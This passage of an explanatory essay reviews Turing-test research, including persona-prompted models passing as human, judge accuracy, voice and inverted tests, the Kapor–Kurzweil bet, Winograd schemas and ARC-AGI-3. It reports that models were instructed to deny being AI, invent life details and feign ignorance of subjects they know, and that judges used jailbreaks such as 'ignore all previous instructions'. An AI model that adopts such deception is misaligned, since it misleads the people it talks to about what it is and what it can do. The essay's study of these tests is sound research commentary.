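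One study compared two versions of the game using the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple version, judges chatted with one witness for two minutes. In the enhanced version, judges who had passed a short quiz questioned a person and the model for five minutes. The judge and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents if the judge was right. When the model was given a persona prompt, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced version.

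The experiment is good evidence that the same machine can appear to pass one version of the test and fail another. It doesn't show how much the bonus helped, because the format, time limit, quiz and bonus all changed at once. The witness in the simple version was always a machine, so the 44% depends on how readily judges answered "human". The model was about 1/400 the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B, so the experiment can't show that a larger model would have failed under the enhanced rules.

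Jones and Bergen accept that incentives could make judges more discerning and suggest testing this. The human witnesses' effort matters too, because a bored witness who gives short, vague answers makes the machine's task easier. Brian Christian suspected that this had happened in some earlier Loebner contests. Rahimov's team offered money to both the judge and the witness, which gave both a reason to expose the machine.

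The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4.5, when given a persona, passed a five-minute, three-party test with ordinary judges. Turing's paper does not rule out any of those conditions. The critics have shown that changing them might change the result, but nobody has yet shown that motivated experts can reliably identify a recent model with a good persona.

### Imitating a particular person

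Researchers have also begun to change the format of the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, with everyone acting as both judge and witness. People still sometimes mistook models for humans.

Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a machine could pass for one particular person. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with a friend and with another player who pretends to be that friend. They first tried it with ten groups of three people who knew one another. Judges identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%.

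The team then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to impersonate its lead author. They gave the model the results of his personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it could also draw on the 50 most relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and others had exchanged over about ten years. The judges were friends who had known him for two to 13 years and did not know that an AI was taking part.

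When the AI competed with another friend who was imitating the author, judges chose the AI as the real author in seven of ten rounds. They chose the author in 13 of the 20 rounds in which he competed with the AI himself. The 95% intervals run from 40% to 89% for the first result and from 43% to 82% for the second, so neither differs significantly from chance. The results are too uncertain to show that the AI was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he was.

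There are other reasons for caution. The author played two games at once in the last round, which may have made him less like himself. The rules also kept players to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged personal questions that would have revealed the impostor. Like the Loebner Prize's early ban on "trickery", this made the game playable by removing some of the best questions. The experiment also had no weak impostor equivalent to ELIZA, and it isn't clear that judges could have detected one, since they did little better than chance even when everyone was human.

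Their comments show some of the AI's weaknesses. It overdid the author's habits, repeating the greeting "Yo bruh" and using too many emojis. It didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, as the author would have. One judge recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

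The result probably depends on how well the judge knows the target. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which people ranked possible replies by how likely a particular volunteer was to have written them. The AI methods tested failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

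## What judges rely on when they decide

Because a win rate doesn't show what persuaded the judges, Jones and Bergen also sorted the questions that judges asked in their three-party study and the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. The usual subjects were daily activities, personal opinions and emotional experiences, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Judges probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing's own example questions include a sum and a chess problem. The most common reason they gave for a verdict was the witness's linguistic style (27%).

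### Popular questions and useful ones

Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or when they tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. Few judges used either strategy. Models have learnt from huge amounts of small talk, and the persona prompt had also prepared them for it, but a jailbreak such as "ignore all previous instructions" exploits hidden instructions that only the machine has. The judges chose their own strategies, though, so those who tried jailbreaks may have been better at the game for other reasons.

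Judges were among the most accurate when they decided that a witness was human because it did not know something. This would have been a poor rule in 1991, when programs knew almost nothing, though even then some judges mistook a Shakespeare expert for a computer. A language model can answer questions about chemistry, tax law and Portuguese grammar within a minute. Very few people can, so "I don't know" has become evidence that a witness is human. The rule works only if the model reveals what it knows. In 2024, Jones and Bergen prompted their models to act as if they knew little about languages or maths, and a judge who looks for ignorance will mistake a model that follows this instruction for a person.

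AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had 784 people from 49 countries type or speak what they would say in imagined situations to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?") or tried to test its abilities. A direct question works on a model trained to admit what it is, but a model instructed to pass as human can deny being an AI and invent details about its life.

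Judges' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what swayed them. A judge may choose an answer because it is short but say they chose it for its warmth. Segersven and Henttonen note a related problem with their Finnish results, which is that low accuracy alone cannot show whether the machine imitated people well or the judges were poor. Answering either question requires comparing the judges' choices with the text they read.

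### Encoding and readout

Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026, measuring the information a text contains about its author (encoding) separately from the judge's use of that information (readout).

The texts came from Strange Stories, a test of social understanding. Each story involves something such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character meant or why they acted that way. People and GPT models answered questions about the same eight stories. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges could not identify the machine by its mistakes, and paired each machine answer with a human one. This gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

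Each of the 3,824 human judges read one story and one pair of answers. Some had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. Four people judged each of the 239 pairs for each combination of instruction and answer order. The model that had written the machine answers also judged the pairs under the same conditions.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, picking the AI's answer | d′ = 1.36 | d′ = 0.77 |
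| People, picking the human's answer | d′ = 1.10 | d′ = 0.27 |
| The model itself, picking the AI's answer | d′ = 0.79 | d′ = 2.09 |
| The model itself, picking the human's answer | d′ = −1.11 | d′ = 2.01 |
| Statistical classifier | 98.3% correct | 92.5% correct |

Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ from whether the judge picked the first or the second answer. A judge with no preference for either position is right with probability Φ(d′/2). By this formula, people's accuracy fell from about 75% to 65% when they looked for the AI's answer and from about 71% to 55% when they looked for the human's. GPT-5's scores of about 2 are close to the maximum of about 2.56, which results from having only four judgements per pair in each order and from the study's correction for perfect scores.

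GPT-4's negative score means it usually picked its own answer when asked for the human one. It tended to choose the longer answer, whichever author it had to find. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so this tendency helped it find its own answers but made it usually miss the human ones.

To find out which features judges used, the researchers measured 12 properties of every answer, including its length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and level of detail. They then worked as follows:

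1. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two answers on every feature.
2. They trained a classifier to predict from these differences which answer was human. Its weights, e, show which features carry information about the author.
3. They trained a second one to predict which answer the judges chose. Its weights, r, show which features the judges acted on.
4. They compared the two sets of weights with a measure called alignment:

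alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

Alignment is 1 if the judges gave every feature the right relative weight in the right direction, and −1 if they had everything backwards.

GPT-4's answers stood out by being longer, more repetitive and freer of typing errors. GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length, and the best clues to them were dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. People still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of these clues. The alignment between the clues people used and those that distinguished the answers fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they looked for the AI's answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human's. When GPT-5 was the judge, its alignment was 0.92 in both tasks.

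### Why the judges are most of the explanation

The classifier's success shows that GPT-5's answers still differed from people's. The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it learnt from labelled pairs, while each person saw a single pair and never found out whether they were right. But GPT-5 had no labelled pairs either, and it still did far better than people. GPT-5 may have recognised its own style, but it could only do so if that style was present in the answers.

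People distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones better when asked to pick the AI's answer (d′ = 0.77) than when asked to pick the human's (d′ = 0.27). Identifying one answer also identifies the other, so both tasks offer the same information, and the gap must come from how people read the answers. Turing tests usually ask judges to identify the human, the version in which people did worse.

The text did become harder to classify, which presumably explains some of the fall in human performance. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.5%. But with GPT-4, people were already wrong more than a quarter of the time, while the classifier was hardly ever wrong.

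People also had limited insight into their own choices. Zhao and colleagues coded every judge's written explanation and compared the features it mentioned with those that predicted the choices. The match was no better than chance when people looked for GPT-5's answer, but it was better in the other three conditions. GPT-5 usually named features that did predict its choices, but it sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described detailed writing as a sign of a machine but was more likely to attribute such writing to a person. Jones and Bergen's 27% for linguistic style is therefore best read as a count of what judges mentioned.

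Short written answers are limited evidence about a full Turing test. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, and Zhao and colleagues gave the GPT models no persona and no instruction to write like a person. A prompt that asked for typing errors and sparse punctuation might remove the two best clues to GPT-5. The 92.5% therefore applies to GPT-5's ordinary prose about eight stories, and a model prompted to deceive might leave fewer clues. Other researchers have since given machine judges transcripts of real games, which provide evidence on this point.

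### Captions, colours and eye movements

A much larger study found that human judges performed poorly on tasks very different from conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models and ran 72,191 tests on them with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. An earlier manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the six tasks. People and models captioned photographs, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, held a conversation, named the main colour of a picture, listed three things in a picture, or looked around a picture. For the last task, the judge watched a sequence of dots and decided whether it recorded a person's gaze or came from a program.

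Judges saw one item at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine, as in a two-party test.

| Task | Human items called human | Machine items called machine | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 0.34 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.41 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.33 |

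The judges did a little better than chance in every task and well in none. They were not all clicking at random, since they did well on most of the deliberately obvious items that the researchers had mixed in to check their attention. But in the eye-movement task, they scored only 50% when the researchers showed a gaze path over the wrong picture. A program that passes this test has therefore fooled people who cannot tell whether a gaze path matches its picture. Judges scored 82% when the fake stared at a single random point.

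Zhang's team also trained simple classifiers on the same items. The classifiers reached a d′ of about 1.5 on captions without seeing the photographs, and 0.8 on conversation from single sentences. Figures in a Russian news report on the published version, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), imply about 1.9 for objects and 1.6 for eye movements. As with the Strange Stories answers, the items contained information that people did not use.

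The clearest case is BlenderBot, a chatbot from before ChatGPT. When it talked to another AI, judges called it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they called people human when two people talked to each other (64%). Of all the language models in the conversation task, it was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier, so it would be at opposite ends of a ranking by human judges and a ranking by similarity to human text.

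Part of the classifiers' lead came from training on more labelled examples than the human judges saw. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only as many examples as some of the judges had received, people were better on captions, the classifier was better on word association, and the two were about equal on conversation. The classifiers also did worse on models missing from their training data. On conversation, they fell slightly behind people in that case, though they saw only single sentences while people read whole exchanges.

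A judge who only reads is in the same position as Colby's psychiatrists, who worked from transcripts, so Zhang's team also ran a live version in which judges used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo on any topic they chose. Every judge was right, but Antipov reports that there were only ten conversations, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 70%. The model was also easier to identify because it refused some questions on the ground that it was an AI, and its reply times and message lengths differed from a person's. In 188 further trials with Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards switched off, judges made some mistakes but became more accurate as the number of exchanges grew.

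A model's success at passing for human was also a poor guide to how well it did the task. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones.

### Voices

Speech gives judges clues that text leaves out. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply by voice. They recorded volunteers talking with each system, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and put the recordings into an online game along with conversations between two people and scripts read by text-to-speech programs. The 397 players made 2,968 judgements and got 73% right. They correctly identified 70% of the human conversations, 84% of those with a voice system and 64% of the text-to-speech readings.

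Players' d′ against the nine systems was about 1.5, far higher than in any of Zhang's tasks. Players judged no system to be human more than 31% of the time, although the researchers had made detection harder by evening out the pauses between speakers and discarding recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine.

Raters then scored the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what the speaker had just told them. They lost points for regular rhythm, misplaced stress, flat emotion and a lack of "um"s and audible breaths. They were also too agreeable. In one example, the reply to a plan to spend five days in Korea is "That's absolutely amazing". Listeners had good reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons had little to do with whether the system had understood the conversation, and an engineer could raise a system's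 score considerably by adding breaths.

### Machines as judges

In 1996 the psychologist Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge and passes if it can tell humans from machines as well as people do. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each of the 557 items contains an original judge's two conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and the new judge has to say which witness was human. The original human judges were right in 54.6% of these games, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for the statistical patterns of machine-written text, was right in 89.4%.

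The persona prompt accounts for most of the language models' errors:

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were close to perfect at identifying the machine when it had no persona, and not far above chance when it had one. The persona, a few lines about a shy young person who likes internet culture, misled them much as it misled people. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, so the games with a persona still contained plenty of information about which witness was the machine, even though the machine was trying to pass and a person was questioning it. This answers much of what the Strange Stories experiment left open. In conversation too, the human judges failed largely because they missed information that was available to them.

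GPTZero identified ELIZA as a machine only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA's replies are absurd as conversation, but they don't have the statistical patterns of a language model's text. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. They also doubt Watt's idea that the inverted test would reveal an understanding of other minds, since a statistical tool does so well without that understanding.

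The benchmark favours the machine judges in two ways. These judges are newer than the models they assessed and may have been trained on those models' writing. They also read conversations in which a human judge had already asked the questions, so their scores don't show that they could ask good questions themselves.

Other results look much worse for machine judges. Nine general-purpose models that judged Li's recordings averaged 45%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. These results are hard to reconcile with those from Hager's transcripts, on which the same kind of model was right three times in four.

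The format probably explains much of the difference. Hager's judges had to choose between two conversations, so they could not call both witnesses human. A chatbot that judges participants one at a time, or has to speak up when it notices a machine, can accept nearly all of them as human just because it seldom calls anyone a machine. Without knowing how often the chatbots mistook people for machines, we can't tell whether they were poor at distinguishing the two or strongly favoured answering "human".

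Li's recordings show how strong that leaning can be. GPT-4o's audio model recognised 96% of the human conversations as human, but only 27% of the conversations with a voice system and less than 1% of the synthetic readings as machine. Its overall accuracy was therefore only 41%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the nine judges, at 63%, but its d′ against the nine voice systems was 0.8, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-4o. Gemini was more accurate overall because it answered "machine" more readily. About two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine voice, so always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine judges.

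Training removes much of the problem. Li and colleagues trained an audio model to rate recordings on the same 18 qualities and to base its verdict on those ratings. It judged 96% of recordings correctly, 23 percentage points more than the human players. It was right on 93% of the synthetic readings, a type of recording absent from its training data. A poor result from a chatbot without such training is therefore weak evidence that a recording or transcript contains no signs of whether the speaker is a human or a machine.

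### Does expertise help?

If people fail mainly at readout, those with more experience of AI should do better. The evidence mostly suggests that they do, but their advantage is uneven.

In the speech game, players who described themselves as most familiar with AI got 78.8% right and the least familiar 64.2%. Younger players also beat older ones, while education and gender made little difference. The players familiar with AI may have done better partly because they were more suspicious, since answering "machine" more often raises a player's score if most of the recordings contain one. Zhang's team avoided this ambiguity by reporting results for human and machine answers separately. On their language tasks, 33 AI experts recognised more of the machine answers than other people did and about as many of the human ones. If the experts had only been more suspicious, they would have mistaken more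 human answers for machine ones, so they were probably better at telling the two apart.

In the Strange Stories experiment, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at picking out GPT-5's answers. They had stopped treating length as a clue and gave weight to punctuation and typing errors instead. They had no advantage when asked to pick out the human's answer instead, or in either task against GPT-4, whose long answers were obvious to everyone. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot use in live games, where a persona prompt may hide the patterns that regular users have learnt to notice.

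Deliberate practice has helped less so far. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each training trial whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant. The training was brief and covered the output of many different models, so the result is weak evidence about what weeks of practice against a single model would do. The classifiers improved with larger training sets, which suggests that there is more to learn than a short session can teach.

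### Cues that last

A judge's experience helps only while machines keep the habits the judge has learnt. Length was the best clue for identifying GPT-4's answers but was almost useless for GPT-5's. Dense punctuation became a more useful clue over the same period, but it may not help with the next model. Refusals exposed GPT-3.5 Turbo in Zhang's live test, but a developer can switch them off.

The lack of typing errors is the main clue that helped judges identify both GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is also among the easiest to hide. AI21 had some of its bots misspell words in 2023, and the Finnish judges who took casual spelling and grammar as a sign of a human in 2026 were usually wrong. The clue still works on undisguised text, such as an essay pasted straight from a chatbot, but it fails in a Turing test because the machine is meant to pass as human.

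Questions aimed at how language models work have been a more accurate guide than any feature of style. Jailbreaks and bizarre remarks were the most accurate strategies in the American games. Finnish judges who drew on the known abilities and limits of language models were the most accurate in their trial, though this result rests on only 24 guesses. Such questions test the witness on something it may not be prepared for. Judges need up-to-date knowledge to use them, because developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks. A judge who relies on a weakness that has since disappeared will take the machine's correct answer as proof that the witness is a person.

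## Passing as human as a milestone of capability

Forecasters predicting when general AI will arrive need an event they can check, and many have chosen a machine passing the Turing test. Other researchers distrusted the test because it rewards deception, so they built replacements that don't involve deception. Both groups treated success at one task as a sign of much broader ability.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

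In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (*Bet 1*, 2002). Under the rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), a computer counts as having human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human.

Each bettor has a seat on a committee of three, and the third member is supposed to hold a middle position. The committee appoints the judges and the human witnesses. A trial then works as follows:

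1. Three judges each chat by text with the computer and with three people they do not know, spending two hours on each. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. The computer and the people may all invent life stories.
3. Each judge says whether each of the four is a human or a machine, and ranks them from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

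The ranking condition is stricter than the 1991 Loebner rule, under which a program had to match only the least convincing person. An excuse like Eugene Goostman's would also be much harder to sustain for two hours. But with only three judges, a machine that has a 30% chance of fooling each one would still fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials. A machine exactly as convincing as the people could also fail the ranking condition, because it would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or somewhat more often since ties count in its favour.

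A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how to combine them. If one success in three were enough, the weak machine's chance of fooling two judges at least once would rise to 52%. The committee can settle this in its detailed rules, and its choice could determine who wins the bet.

The rules also define a human, including a judge, as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, internally or externally. Judges therefore can't use a detector such as GPTZero, which was much better than people at identifying the machine in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. A computer could win the bet for Kurzweil even if it left plenty of evidence that it was a machine.

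The bet runs until the end of 2029, and GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games does not meet its terms. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that after Goostman's supposed pass, Kurzweil published a transcript to show the program's shortcomings and predicted a long period of dubious claims. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, its 525 forecasters put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

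### Metaculus and the date of general AI

A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), requires that the judges know about AI and that all the human participants try to stop the AI from passing. The human witnesses must therefore do their best to show that they are human, which excludes the bored or playful witnesses who made the machine's task easier in some earlier tests.

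The pass mark is low. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the AI passes if half the judges pick a person as most likely to be the machine, even if the other half all identify the AI correctly. A judge guessing at random would be right one time in six, so an AI could pass even if experts identified it three times as often as chance.

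In October 2025, the estimate from 175 forecasters on Metaculus was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Manifold's market *AGI When?* uses a similar test to date artificial general intelligence and refers traders to Metaculus's criteria or the bet's. In May 2026 its expected year was 2046. The difference may be partly statistical, since a few very late possibilities can raise an average considerably. The questions also differ, because Manifold's is about when a system capable of passing exists, while Metaculus's requires a credible published report of a pass. A Metaculus forecast is therefore partly a guess about when somebody will organise and pay for a suitable test.

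Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with four conditions. One is reliably passing a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. If so, the date when AI counts as "weakly general" depends mainly on when a system can pass as human to judges who are trying to identify the machine, even if it met the other three conditions years earlier.

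### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test of understanding that needed neither deception nor a judge. In 2011 he proposed one made of Winograd schemas, named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known item is:

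"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but they take "it" to mean the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need to know that an object must be smaller than its container. An examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A simple rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average. Dennett's question about the parade permit was a version of Winograd's own example.

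*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of this test. At its only contest, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 problems from books that resembled the original schemas, and the best scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first above-chance score on the original schemas, 57.1%, to 2018. By November 2019, a language model given extra training on similar sentences scored 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

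That result is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a program uses the changed word correctly in some pairs and gives the same answer to both sentences in the rest. It gets full marks on the first group and half marks on the second. If the first group makes up a fraction u of the pairs, its average score is:

u + (1 − u)/2

A score of 90% then corresponds to u = 0.8, which means the program ignores the crucial word in a fifth of the pairs.

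Word associations also made some answers easy to guess. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs but seldom about repairing trees. Researchers found 37 such items among 273, too few to explain the whole result. Kocijan and colleagues cite further work in which researchers also blamed lenient scoring and the leakage of relevant knowledge from huge training sets. When the researchers corrected for these problems, the models' scores fell significantly.

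The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving understanding. Another researcher had predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the test, and Kocijan, who built the first system to do much better than chance, was a graduate student at the time.

Kocijan and colleagues think their main mistake was assuming that a program would need common sense to interpret these pronouns because people use it to do so. Their examples of language models failing at common sense date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show what models can do now. But a 90% score in 2019 could not show whether a model understood containers in general or could use that knowledge only to choose between two nouns, so researchers had to give it other tasks to find out.

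### ARC-AGI-3 and the moving gap

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle sets that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, uses no language. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". This makes ARC-AGI a gap test, like a CAPTCHA, although its purpose is to measure AI progress.

The third version, which the Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score for each completed level depends on the number of moves, a, compared with the number a typical successful person needed, h:

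score = (h/a)²

The score has a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first of five levels earns at most a fifteenth of the score for that game. The four models tested at launch in March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, but they may still have completed some of the easy opening levels.

The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them completed, so the selection guaranteed the 100% figure. A typical person would probably score lower.

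Models improved quickly. The table combines scores from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scoreboard on ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Faisal's news report on the year's results, *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Released or tested, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | no data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no data |
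| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first in the adapted setup, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 percentage points higher than it in the standard one.

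ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies' models, and thinks a future general AI should succeed in it. But the people who set the human benchmark could keep their train of thought between moves, which the standard setup doesn't let models do. Preserved reasoning is also useful for tasks other than these games, so the adapted score is the better guide to what a model can do in practice. A score is a worse guide when the model is given advice written for particular games. With software that outside researchers had built around three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, so much of the 97.1% was due to the researchers' work.

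A gap test can show that models have improved, but its scores are a poor measure of how much they can do. Suppose people can do 1,000 tasks and the best model can do 900 of them. A designer builds a test from the other 100, and the model scores zero, mainly because of how the designer chose the tasks. Its successor can also do half of those 100 tasks, so it scores 50%, although the share of all 1,000 tasks that the models can do has risen only from 90% to 95%. The improvement is real, but the test makes it look much larger than it is relative to everything the model could already do.

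Models also do not master tasks in order of how hard people find them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, cites a study of human players which found that a puzzle's difficulty for people did not correlate with its difficulty for AI. A model's score on such puzzles therefore cannot place it at the level of, say, a child of a certain age.

Scores can also rise when models train on very similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that this happened with earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the series' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. For the third version, the Foundation kept most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. The jump from 0.5% to 70.3% in the standard setup is therefore good evidence that models became much better at learning unfamiliar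 games. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

The Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general AI, and it said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove this. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". It now plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at what Faisal's report calls the "invention gap". Such a test can show which weakness has disappeared, but nobody knows how many remain until someone looks for them.

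### What a pass or a failure can show

Kurzweil's rules treat a pass as proof of human-level intelligence, but the tests people have run give several reasons to reject that inference. Goostman's character made its bad answers seem excusable. GPT-4.5 won most of its games only when given a persona, which did not make it any better at mathematics, planning or anything else a general AI would need. Block's imaginary machine shows that even a perfect pass would not logically prove intelligence, but the much simpler practical problem is that a weak system can pass a weak test.

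Inferring a lack of ability from failure is worse than inferring ability from a pass. A machine can fail because it knows more than a person would, or because it is honest. A model that admits to being an AI will fail as soon as a judge asks, however capable it is. To pass, it would have to become more willing to deceive, but it would not need to become more intelligent.

This is more than a theoretical worry. In 2026, Faisal reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true.

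No score in an imitation game would have predicted this result, and producing it during an interview would have revealed that the witness was a machine. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so a judge who received one within two hours would have good reason to conclude that the witness was not human. The judge would have reason to draw the same conclusion about a witness that answered expert questions in ten fields without a pause.

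Gap tests can miss ability in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet did badly on simple puzzle games. The Decoder attributes its 7.8% score to a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In one game, no leading model on the official scoreboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

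The objection that a proof shows only a narrow ability, while conversation tests a general one, has some merit. Computers can check proofs automatically, and models have advanced fastest on tasks with such clear feedback, so a system might prove theorems and still be poor at advising a friend or noticing that a customer is upset. That is a reason to test those abilities as well, but it doesn't justify treating a failed impersonation as evidence that a system is weak at everything else.

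### The case for a long test

The best defence of Turing's game is that hardly anyone has run it in a demanding form. If the judges are experts who have two hours, a large reward for being right and the freedom to ask anything, a machine can't rely on small talk. A judge can teach it an invented card game and play it an hour later, or ask for a story, change one event and see whether the consequences change too. The machine has to remember what it has said, learn new things and answer questions nobody prepared it for.

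Such a test would also be hard to make obsolete. The answers to a fixed set of Winograd schemas can leak into training data, and developers can train models on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. An expert judge can invent new questions and concentrate on whatever current models do badly. Kocijan and colleagues set out to replace the Turing test with something easier to score, but they ended up recommending free-form answers or interactive questioning, accepting that these would be harder to score. Their experience is a good reason to keep a questioner who can respond to the answers.

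The invented pass rates below illustrate how much more a long test would show. Suppose a system is equally likely to be broadly capable or a weak imitator.

| | Short test | Long expert test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak imitator passes | 50% | 2% |
| Capable system passes | 70% | 50% |
| Chance that a system is capable, given a pass | 58% | 96% |
| Chance that a system is capable, given a failure | 38% | 34% |

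Passing the short test barely changes the odds that a system is capable, because the weak system passes nearly as often. Passing the long one is strong evidence of capability. Failing the long test is hardly more informative than failing the short one, since many capable systems fail it too. Experts with two hours will find differences that have nothing to do with ability, as French argued. Longer questioning therefore makes a pass better evidence of capability, but it does little to support the claim that a capable system must pass.

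A more modest defence works even for short tests. Jones and Bergen argue that their results matter because they show whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A five-minute test with ordinary judges measures exactly that for a five-minute text chat with an ordinary stranger. GPT-4.5's persona doesn't weaken this defence, because anyone using the model to impersonate people could write one too. The result is misleading only when people apply it to longer relationships, more careful judges or work that requires more than conversation.

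### What such a test should report

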